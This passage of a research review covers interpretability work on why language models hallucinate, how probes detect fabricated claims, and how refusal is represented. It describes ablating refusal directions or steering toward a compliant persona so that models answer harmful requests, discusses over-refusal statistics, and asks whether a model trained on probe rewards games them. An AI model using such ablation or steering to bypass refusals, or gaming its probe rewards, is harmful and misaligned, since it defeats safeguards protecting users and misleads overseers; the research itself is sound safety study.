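Newer models also seem to make both kinds of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) examines 12,293 factual prompts in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. A model might wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago are often mentioned together. It might complete the same prompt about Brenda Johnston, an obscure person, with "Portland" even though it has no such association. To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked attention from the later tokens to the subject's name and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. They called an error *associated* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise.

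In Llama-3-8B, 1,406 errors were classed as associated and 7,381 as unassociated. The rule used to sort the errors probably misses some associated ones, because many correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers. Corrupting the activations at the subject or at the last token affected associated errors and correct answers similarly, and affected unassociated errors much less. This is better evidence that associated errors and correct answers share a mechanism than the attention results, which partly follow from how the researchers sorted the errors.

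The errors also depended on how well known the subject was. For the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, the shares were 34% and 14%. A model that declines to answer only when a name is unfamiliar would avoid many of the unassociated errors but few of the associated ones.

A fine-tuning experiment supports this. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to decline 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 others that it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same rate as for prompts it had answered correctly (29.5%). When trained on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of the prompts that had led to them. The model therefore did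 not learn to decline based on whether its answer would be false.

### Competing associations

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how a model can know the relevant facts and still choose the wrong answer. In one example, a model is asked which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, yet the model chooses him. Both musicians recorded for the label, but the model may associate it much more strongly with Clapton.

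They describe the choice as a competition between two "keys", hidden associations that lead to the right answer $r$ or the wrong answer $w$. Under simplifying assumptions, the odds of the right answer for a question $x$ are proportional to

$$\frac{\pi(k_r)}{\pi(k_w)} \times \frac{P(x \mid k_r)}{P(x \mid k_w)}$$

where $\pi(k)$ is how common a key was in training and $P(x \mid k)$ is how strongly the question is associated with it. Suppose the wrong key was three times as common, but the question fits the right key twice as well. If nothing else affects the choice, the odds are 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, and the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time despite having the better evidence for the right one.

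Tong and colleagues tested the role of frequency by training three models further on facts about invented people and varying how often one fact appeared with each person. The more uneven the exposure, the more the models' preferences shifted toward the person who had appeared with the fact more often. At the most uneven setting, the shift was 0.56 in Ministral-3, 0.23 in Qwen2.5 and 0.06 in Llama-3.2, where zero means no shift. This is good evidence that frequency can influence the choice, though the size of the effect varied widely between models.

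The researchers also took questions that asked a model to choose between two scientists and replaced the embeddings of single keywords with an average embedding. This changed the model's preference by 0.45 on average when its original answer was wrong and 0.50 when it was right, so strong dependence on one keyword is not a sign of error. Pairs of keywords pushed toward opposite answers more often when the model was wrong (19.3% of pairs) than when it was right (13.7%). This difference fits the account but is modest. The researchers changed only the input, so they have not located a "key" in the model's activations or traced a circuit for the competition.

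Errors of this kind persist in more capable models. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Between 2.5% and 37.2% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of the cases where a model answered wrongly, it correctly answered separate questions about the facts it needed. This evidence is behavioural, so it shows that these models can fail to apply facts they know, but not how the failure happens.

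### Hallucination neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a more general cause. They collected 1,000 questions that a model answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it got wrong every time, and trained a sparse classifier on the contributions of individual MLP neurons. In each of six models, under 0.1% of the neurons were enough to predict false answers fairly well. The same neurons also predicted false answers in the base models, so fine-tuning did not create them.

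When the researchers amplified these neurons, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, such as the idea that cats have feathers. They also more often followed misleading passages, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and complied with harmful requests. The effects were uneven, and in some tests compliance fell as amplification increased. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply, with hallucination as one result. That could help explain why a model answers at all, but not why it retrieves a particular wrong fact.

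A follow-up raises doubts about the neurons' role in false answers. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Suppressing the selected neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues take this as confirming a causal effect, but suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations should not make a model less accurate. Their scoring rule counts declining as a wrong answer, so the accuracy figures alone cannot show whether the model gave more false answers or declined more often.

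The choice of neurons was also partly arbitrary. The classifier selected 22 neurons in Gemma across three datasets, and 19 of them were strongly correlated with neurons it left out. A sparse classifier tends to keep one neuron from a correlated group and drop the rest, so a slightly different training sample can produce a different list. Cavus and colleagues suggest also intervening on the correlated neurons, which would test whether the selected ones have any special role.

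## Can a probe tell when a model is making something up?

A probe can predict that an answer is false without explaining why the model gave it. Researchers have tested most of these detectors on short trivia answers, which are easy to mark as right or wrong. Long answers are harder to mark because a page of legal history, for example, may contain nine real names and one invented one.

### Labels from web search

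In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each token as a model writes it. They had models answer thousands of questions on medicine, famous people, court cases and research literature. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates, citations and similar items, which the researchers call entities, and searched the web for each one. They counted an entity as hallucinated unless the search supported it.

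These labels contain many errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In another test, the researchers inserted errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, and Claude found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If these rates held for answers in which one entity in five is invented, about 44% of the entities labelled as hallucinated would be real.

The linear probe is a logistic regression applied at every token, about 95% of the way through the layers. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. Training increasingly focuses on this highest score because often only part of an entity is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's weights, which can slightly change what the model writes.

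For comparison, the researchers used three measures of uncertainty. Perplexity is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens it wrote, and entropy is high when it spread its probability over many possible next tokens. Semantic entropy requires sampling several answers and grouping those with the same meaning, then measuring how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. The AUC scores for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model tested, were:

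| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The training data did not include the medical or maths benchmarks. The probes' advantage is clearest on long answers, but on trivia questions with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, plain entropy did slightly better than the linear probe (0.94 against 0.92).

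### AUC and false alarms

AUC is another name for AUROC. Suppose a probe gives three invented names scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three real names scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each invented name with each real one gives nine pairs. The invented name scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

AUC does not depend on how common invented names are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. In long answers, the linear probe on the 70B model catches 64.5% of hallucinated entities when its threshold is set to flag 10% of real ones. If a share $b$ of all entities is hallucinated, the share of alarms that are correct is

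$$\frac{0.645\,b}{0.645\,b + 0.10\,(1-b)}$$

With some invented values of $b$, 1,000 entities would give:

| Hallucinated entities | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 129 | 80 | 62% |
| 50 | 32 | 95 | 25% |
| 10 | 6 | 99 | 6% |

When a model is more accurate, a larger share of the probe's flags at a given threshold are false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the probe would miss more hallucinations.

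Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold and having it say "I don't know" instead. On a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this impractical.

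### Falsehood, uncertainty or style?

A probe with an AUC of 0.87 may be detecting falsehood, but it may also be detecting uncertainty, an unfamiliar topic, or a kind of text in which errors are common.

LoRA probes usually work almost as well on text that a different model generated. When Obeso and colleagues ran each of five models on the others' answers, the probes usually scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. These probes had no access to the internal activity of the model that generated the text, so they must have relied on the text and on what the probed model had learned about the subject. They could not have been detecting the act of invention. Probes on larger models did better, as one would expect if knowledge matters.

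Uncertainty about the next token cannot fully explain the probes' scores either, since perplexity and entropy did much worse on long answers. Many other detectors do depend on uncertainty. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model in many wordings. They separated persistent confident errors from cases where the model never answered correctly but sometimes admitted doubt. Seven uncertainty-based detectors gave the admitted doubts an average score of 0.61 and the persistent confident errors 0.54. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the confident errors that remained. Detectors that used internal activations did better on these errors than those that used the answer's wording, but results varied widely between methods.

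A detector can also score well by recognising the type of task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines a dataset in which models answer questions, summarise documents or turn structured data into text. For Llama-2 7B, 86% of the data-to-text answers contained hallucinations, compared with about half of the others. Labelling all the data-to-text answers, and no others, as hallucinated gave an AUC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector, reached 0.73 to 0.75 on the whole dataset but 0.40 on the data-to-text answers, which is worse than guessing.

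Obeso and colleagues report each dataset separately, so differences between datasets cannot inflate their scores in this way. But within a dataset, some topics may still produce more errors than others.

### Errors that look like correct recall

The strongest evidence that probes detect unfamiliarity comes from Cheang and colleagues. They trained separate detectors for associated errors, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, and for unassociated ones. Each detector had to distinguish one kind of error from correct answers. The AUC scores for Llama-3-8B were:

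| Detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views predict unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do, even though page views don't measure anything inside the model. Much of the probes' success on these errors could therefore come from picking up on how obscure the subject is.

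Unassociated errors may be easier for a probe to find because their activations cluster together. By layer 25, the last-token activations for these errors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. Correct answers and associated errors were more spread out, with an average of about 0.2 within each group. In unassociated errors, little information about the subject reaches the last token, so its activation mostly reflects the wording that the prompts share. Associated errors form no such cluster and overlap with correct answers.

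Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. This is a fair reading of their results, but an AUC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the activations may contain some information about truth. The contrast in the attention row comes partly from how they sorted the errors.

Hu and colleagues found something similar with questions about pairs of scientists. On questions where Llama-3.1-8B had both relevant facts available, three detectors based on internal states scored between 0.57 and 0.73. A checker that could read the scientists' full profiles scored 0.93, catching errors that the internal detectors often missed.

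Some results are harder to explain by unfamiliarity. The probes trained on names and dates also detected wrong maths solutions, which usually contain no obscure names. However, each solution's score is its highest token score, so longer solutions have more chances to score high. Harder problems probably have longer solutions, so this result needs a control for length. *The Detectability Gap* (2026), which seems to be about models that write by gradually removing noise, reports that a subject's popularity did not predict which hallucinations were hard to detect. Obeso and colleagues do not report associated and unassociated errors separately, so their overall scores cannot show whether unfamiliarity explains the probes' success.

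### New datasets and languages

Probes often do worse on new kinds of questions, which suggests that they don't detect falsehood itself. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2024) found that detectors based on internal states did not transfer across datasets without further training, according to *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026). Most later results are similar. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe that scored 0.80 on its own dataset but 0.51 on another. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports tests in which probes were trained on two question sets and tested on a third, and the result was clearly meaningful for only one of the three. *The Detectability Gap* reports a smaller drop in the same kind of test, from 0.793 to 0.748.

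One reason may be that different datasets produce different directions. Lee and colleagues found that the differences in means between true and false answers were roughly perpendicular across datasets, so a direction learned on one would be of little use on another. The best layer can change too. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that several untrained scores worked best in layers 30–31 for maths but in layers 14–16 for history and counting.

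Varied training data seems to help. Obeso and colleagues trained some probes only on long answers and others only on trivia. When tested on trivia, the long-answer probes did almost as well as the trivia probes, with an AUC less than 0.05 lower. When tested on long answers, the trivia probes scored about 0.10 lower than the long-answer probes, so trivia labels are a poor substitute for labelled long answers, even though they are easier to get.

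Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested transfer between languages. They translated 772 English questions into Arabic and recorded how six models' activations changed between layers, along with attention patterns and token probabilities. A small neural network then learned to detect false answers from this data. Its AUC on Arabic answers depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Trained on Arabic | Trained on English |
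|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ALLaM-7B | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

The two models built mainly for Arabic did worst. Alansari and colleagues suggest that these models' representations of Arabic and English are less closely aligned. Transfer in one direction does not guarantee transfer in the other. For Aya-23-8B, a detector trained on Arabic scored 0.57 on English, compared with 0.83 for one trained on English. Because the detector used summaries of the activations, we cannot tell from these results whether a single linear direction for falsehood works in both languages.

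### Do more complex detectors work better?

Comparisons on the same data give little reason to prefer complex detectors. Lee and colleagues compared detectors using true and false answers that the models read but did not write. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights reached an average AUC of 0.952 and did at least as well as twelve detectors with more complex designs. The 20 most useful neurons changed considerably when the researchers changed the training sample, which adds to the doubts about whether a fixed set of hallucination neurons exists.

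Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report the opposite. Their MLP probe scored 0.95 on long answers and their linear probe 0.90, though the linear probe had the higher AUC on medical answers. The comparison is weak evidence because each probe's AUC is identical to its accuracy to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different measures.

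Sparse autoencoder features have not clearly helped either. On the three-task dataset, Dubanowska and colleagues scored 0.71 with these features and 0.80 with a linear probe, although the features did slightly better on question answering alone. Chen, Fan and colleagues (*HalluSAE*, 2026) selected 100 features that favoured wrong answers over right ones in Gemma-2-9B. Their detector scored 0.93 and the best competing method 0.84, but on a new dataset the scores were 0.80 and 0.79. None of the competing methods was a plain linear probe on the same layers, so the comparison does not show how much the sparse features helped.

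### Training a model with probe scores

A probe uses far fewer resources than searching the web for every claim, so it could supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better outputs. But the model could learn to score well on the probe without becoming more accurate. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried using probes as the reward for the chat version of Gemma 3 12B.

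The method uses four probes, trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that could search the web. One probe locates factual claims in the text, and another estimates whether each claim is hallucinated. When a claim looks doubtful, the model must maintain, retract or correct it in a separate context. The other two probes score retractions and corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.

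The researchers computed the reward from a frozen copy of the original model that reads the new model's text, so the model in training can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by shifting its activations to suit the probe. The rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it chose the best of 32 attempted corrections. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made the rest of its answer more accurate, which contributed 35 points, and resolving the errors themselves contributed 13. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no extra training, the original model produced roughly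 31% fewer hallucinations, so much of the improvement didn't require training against the probes.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had learned to game the probes. They measured hallucinations with Gemini and web search, so a model that had only learned to satisfy the probes should not have improved. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so saying less does not explain its improvement. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks were similar to the original's, and the largest drop was two points. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time.

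These checks are good evidence against crude gaming, but Gemini both supplied the training labels and measured the result. A way of writing that misleads Gemini could have been rewarded in training and then counted as an improvement in the evaluation. The researchers audited samples by hand, though a separate fact-checking method would be a stronger test. They also acknowledge that a model might learn to evade the probes with further training.

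In the final system, the monitoring probes caught 56% of the hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. It had no chance to correct the errors the probes missed. If these probes detect associated errors as poorly as the ones Cheang and colleagues tested, many confident mistakes about well-known subjects would remain.

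## How does a model come to refuse?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports controlling refusal in 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, using a single direction in each model's activations. This direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing it made the models answer many harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

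The basic effect also holds in newer models. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) removed such a direction from Llama-3.1-8B, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 87% to 2%. Removing a random direction instead gave a refusal rate of 89%. This is good evidence that the direction influences refusal, but it does not show that refusal is one-dimensional, because a difference in means is always a single direction, however many mechanisms contribute to it.

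Suppose a model has one feature for violence and another for illegality, at right angles, and either can trigger a refusal. If both average 1 unit higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, the difference in means is $(1, 1)$. Removing that direction from the activation $(1, 1)$ leaves $(0, 0)$. Both features disappear, the model stops refusing, and it looks as if there was only one refusal feature. A request that activates only the violence feature would reveal the mistake, because removing the same direction from $(2, 0)$ leaves $(1, -1)$, which still has half of the violence feature.

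### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They looked for directions that would make refusal steadily more likely as more of the direction was added, and whose removal would stop refusals of harmful requests while leaving replies to harmless ones nearly unchanged.

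The optimised directions had fewer side effects. Removing the difference in means lowered seven models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, by 3.0 to 8.3 points, compared with 1.8 to 4.4 points for removing an optimised direction. The average difference between harmful and harmless prompts therefore seems to include more than refusal.

They then searched for whole sets of refusal directions. A cone contains every combination

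$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

except zero, where the vectors $b_i$ are at right angles to one another. To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and removed each one from the model in turn. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. In the smaller models, many of the directions in the larger cones had only weak effects.

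A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if it has only one refusal mechanism. Suppose the later layers respond to only one direction, $r^*$. Five perpendicular unit vectors can each have a component of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, along $r^*$. Every unit vector in their cone has at least as large a component, so adding any of them would make refusal more likely. Removal is a stricter test. If an activation lies along $r^*$, removing one of the five vectors reduces its component along $r^*$ by only a fifth. If that still stops many refusals, either refusal depends on a sharp threshold or the model uses more than $r^*$. Wollschläger and colleagues measured their cones by removal, so their results count against the simplest single-direction account.

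Perpendicular directions can also influence each other. The researchers found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, so removing one leaves the other unchanged at the same layer. But removing either one weakened the other in later layers, so the computation in between connects them. They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing one does not change the other's cosine similarity with the activations at any layer.

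Several directions met this criterion and still affected refusal more than random directions did, though each further direction had a smaller effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together stopped more refusals, and removing four or more stopped more than removing the difference in means did. Combining differences in means from several layers brought no such improvement. The researchers conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

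The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by optimisation are the best evidence that refusal involves several mechanisms, but interventions on optimised directions are also the most likely to activate pathways that the model does not normally use. They found that suitably optimised text in a prompt could weaken the first of these directions. Inputs can therefore affect it, but it is not yet known whether the model uses it on ordinary requests.

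### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that require abilities they lack, or that treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used difference in means to compute a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including these and several kinds of harmful request. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for incomplete or impossible requests.

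Despite these differences, steering along almost any of the directions had much the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The wording of the refusals differed, however. The direction for questions that treat the model as human produced reminders that it is not human, the direction for incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced moral judgements.

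The similar refusal rates are weaker evidence than they look, because differences between directions can't show up when a model refuses nearly everything. At the reported strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers used. The parallel rise at lower strengths is more informative. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B-Chat, which left both rates at about 50%, the starting point the researchers had built into the test set.

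Removing the directions gave less uniform results. In Gemma, removing any single category's direction reversed at most about 14% of refusals, but removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81%. Removing the mixed direction reversed 87% in Qwen and 70% in Llama 3 8B, also more than removing any single category's direction.

A shared component could explain why the directions worked alike when added but not when removed. Suppose the direction for category $i$ is

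$$r_i = c + s_i$$

where $c$ is common to all categories and $s_i$ is specific to one, and all these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. Any two categories then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is in the observed range. Adding any $r_i$ adds the same $c$, so the model refuses, and $s_i$ could affect the wording. But if an activation lies along $c$, removing one $r_i$ takes away only half of it. Removing the average of 11 such directions takes away 11/12, because averaging shrinks the specific parts.

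Sparse autoencoder features are consistent with this account. Joad and colleagues found a small set of features that many categories share and a larger set of specialised ones, such as features for legal disclaimers. Steering with the features most associated with refusal again raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, while random features had much weaker effects.

One of the removal results is hard to reconcile with the others. The researchers report that removing a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals and left 30% to 50% of the refusals in non-safety categories. Yet removing the same direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals in the test on all categories together. The evidence that a shared component exists therefore seems stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much refusal depends on it.

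### Refusals of harmless requests

A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request because the request resembles a harmful one. For example, it might decline to rate the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?". *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares such errors with justified refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The direction for over-refusal only partly matched the one for harmful requests, with a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17. It also differed between tasks. When the model wrongly refused to translate a sentence, its activations stayed close to those for translations it had agreed to do and did not move toward those for harmful requests. Removing the general refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%, but over-refusals only from 55% to 25%. A method that accounted for the task eliminated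 over-refusals in this test, but it also reduced refusals of harmful requests to 30%.

Maskey and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of refusal have distinct geometries, but the evidence is thin. Their main dataset contains only 48 over-refusals, 28 from translation and 20 from sentiment analysis. Averaging so few 4,096-dimensional activations gives a noisy estimate, and noise alone lowers cosine similarity. Probes distinguished the two kinds perfectly from the first layers, but the researchers acknowledge that this may reflect surface differences between the datasets. The general direction also contributed to over-refusal, since removing it eliminated more than half of the errors.

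Goel and colleagues found that a general refusal direction made a larger contribution in a more serious case, the refusal to engage with people who disclose suicidal thoughts. They computed the direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, excluding anything about suicide or self-harm. It still predicted which disclosures a model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B.

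They then removed the direction and tested the models on samples chosen to include many refusals. In Llama, the share of replies that refused, deflected or otherwise failed to engage fell from 30–39% to under 1%. In Phi-4-mini, explicit refusals also fell to under 1%, but 10–19% of replies still failed to engage. Random directions had much smaller effects.

These results are in tension with the claim that over-refusal follows its own geometry, though both studies found that the general direction contributes. How much it contributes may depend on the request, as expected if refusals share a component but also have parts specific to the topic or task. The two groups could test this by running the same interventions on each other's prompts.

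In five of six comparisons, removing the refusal direction increased the share of replies to these disclosures in which a language model judge flagged problems, such as inattention to the person's distress or inaccurate information. Instructions developed with clinicians reduced both refusals and these problems.

The instructions also moved activations away from refusal along the general direction. To measure the effect of this shift, the researchers reversed it while keeping the instructions in the prompt. In Phi-4-mini, refusals of posts from Reddit rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but the judge still flagged only 3.7% of replies, compared with 44.7% without the instructions. The shift therefore explains part of the change in refusal but little of the improvement in the replies. In Llama, reversing the shift did not bring refusals back.

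### Does refusal depend on the model's persona?

A model's persona, the character it presents in its replies, may also affect whether it refuses. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a difference in means between prompts that elicited a compliant persona and those that elicited the opposite. Steering toward the compliant persona reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

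In Llama, 56% of the steered replies were incoherent or only partly answered the request and 42% complied, so much of this drop does not represent successful compliance. The cosine similarity between the persona and refusal directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. The persona direction was therefore not simply the reverse of the refusal direction, but steering strongly along it would still subtract some of the refusal direction.

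To find out where the persona takes effect, Zhong and Li added its direction at layer 20 and then removed it at various layers. Removal at layer 20 restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, but this mostly undoes the addition before it can have any effect. Removal at layer 22 still restored the rate to 85.9%, whereas removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. Removal at layer 24 restored it only to 49.8%, so most of the suppression in Llama must happen after layer 22.

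Zhong and Li conclude that the persona controls whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed. As further evidence, they report that adding the refusal direction at late layers partly restored refusals, while adding it at layer 14 did not. But the replies after the addition at layer 14 contained almost no harmful information, even though the classifier counted 96% of Llama's replies as compliance. The addition at layer 14 evidently disrupted the replies in some other way, as the researchers suspect, so this comparison adds little support for their conclusion.

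Every condition except the baseline began by adding the persona direction, so the experiments show that a strong push toward compliance can override refusal late in the model, but not that the model's usual persona plays this role in ordinary refusals. Removing the persona direction from an unsteered model would test this more directly.

### From a specific hazard to a refusal

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from the words of a request to a refusal, which a refusal direction does not show. The request was for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. In the attribution graph, features for the specific hazard lead to general features for harmful requests. If other hazards feed into the same general features, this would explain why one direction can influence refusals on so many topics. The graph covers only one request, so it cannot show whether they do.

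Attribution graphs may also show which features matter better than activation strength does. *CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that in Gemma-3-1B, the feature with the most influence on the output in such graphs affected refusal more than features that earlier methods had selected by activation, although those methods also used a different kind of feature.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu looked for a refusal circuit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the refusal direction at layer 15 to divide the search in two. One part looked for the connections, or edges, that produce the direction's value, and the other for the edges that carry its effect to the output. They scored a set of edges $C$ with

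$$F = \frac{m(\text{only } C) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}, \qquad N = \frac{m(\text{clean}) - m(C \text{ ablated})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}$$

Here $m$ is the quantity of interest, such as the direction's value at layer 15. In "only $C$", the edges in $C$ have their clean values and all others have corrupted ones, while "$C$ ablated" is the reverse. An $F$ near 100% means the edges in $C$ are sufficient to restore $m$, and an $N$ near 100% means $m$ depends on them.

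For the first part, the corrupted run used the same harmful prompt, with the refusal direction removed throughout the model. A connected graph of 699 of the 260,956 candidate edges (0.27%) reached an $F$ of 98.8% and an $N$ of 93.9%.

The behavioural tests used a different set, the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, which did not have to form connected paths. The model normally refused 93.8% of 64 harmful prompts, and 6.3% with the direction removed. It refused 95.3% when only these 3,000 edges had clean values, and 20.3% when these edges were ablated. The researchers also measured the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt, where positive values favour refusing. Ablating the selected edges lowered the log-odds from 4.9 to −9.7, while ablating three random sets of the same size left them between 4.5 and 4.7. Restoring only the activation's component along the refusal direction at layer 15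 raised the log-odds from −9.7 to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss.

For the second part, the researchers steered the model against refusal and searched for the edges that carried the effect. They found a connected graph of 8,000 edges, about 4% of the candidates, and compared it with a random graph:

| Condition | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No steering | 98.4% |
| Steering | 3.1% |
| Steering through the selected edges only | 9.4% |
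| Steering through random edges only | 98.4% |
| Steering with the selected edges blocked | 98.4% |
| Steering with random edges blocked | 7.8% |

These controls are convincing evidence that the selected edges carry the effect of steering. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu point out that the model may not use the same edges when it refuses without steering. They also say that the 699-edge graph explains how the model recovers the direction after someone removes it, not how a harmful request normally produces it. They studied one model, and their search method returns one high-scoring circuit, though others may work as well.

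The choice of corrupted run may also exaggerate how much of refusal the direction explains. The researchers made the corrupted run differ from the clean one only by removing the refusal direction, so any difference they had to restore was a consequence of that removal. For sycophancy, where they compared natural instructions, the chosen direction explained less than a third of the difference. A comparable test for refusal would swap the component along the direction between a prompt the model refuses and a similar one it answers.

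A circuit covering the whole route from input to output, made by combining the 699-edge graph with 10,000 later edges, preserved refusal on 90.6% of prompts. A circuit with the same number of edges found by direct search preserved it on only 51.6%, and a connected circuit found by direct search needed 21,605 edges to reach a similar $F$. The refusal direction is therefore a useful place to divide the computation, but both the combined circuit and the 21,605-edge circuit are too large for a person to check edge by edge.

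Patching a single attention head is unlikely to reveal much about a computation spread over so many edges. When Maskey and colleagues patched individual heads in Llama at the last token, the most effective ones reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals. We would expect this if many components contribute, though backup components could also hide a single head's importance.

### Do the accounts conflict?

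Most of these findings are compatible. A direction describes a change to the activations that affects refusal, a cone describes a range of such changes, and a circuit describes how the model computes and uses them. Researchers could find all three in a model whose representations of specific hazards feed into a general signal for harmful requests. The average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts would contain this signal along with traces of particular topics. Directions for different categories of harm would share the signal, as would many directions in a cone. A circuit could pass through it, and a large change to the activations in late layers could still override it. This account plausibly combines results from different models, but nobody has traced all of it in a single model.

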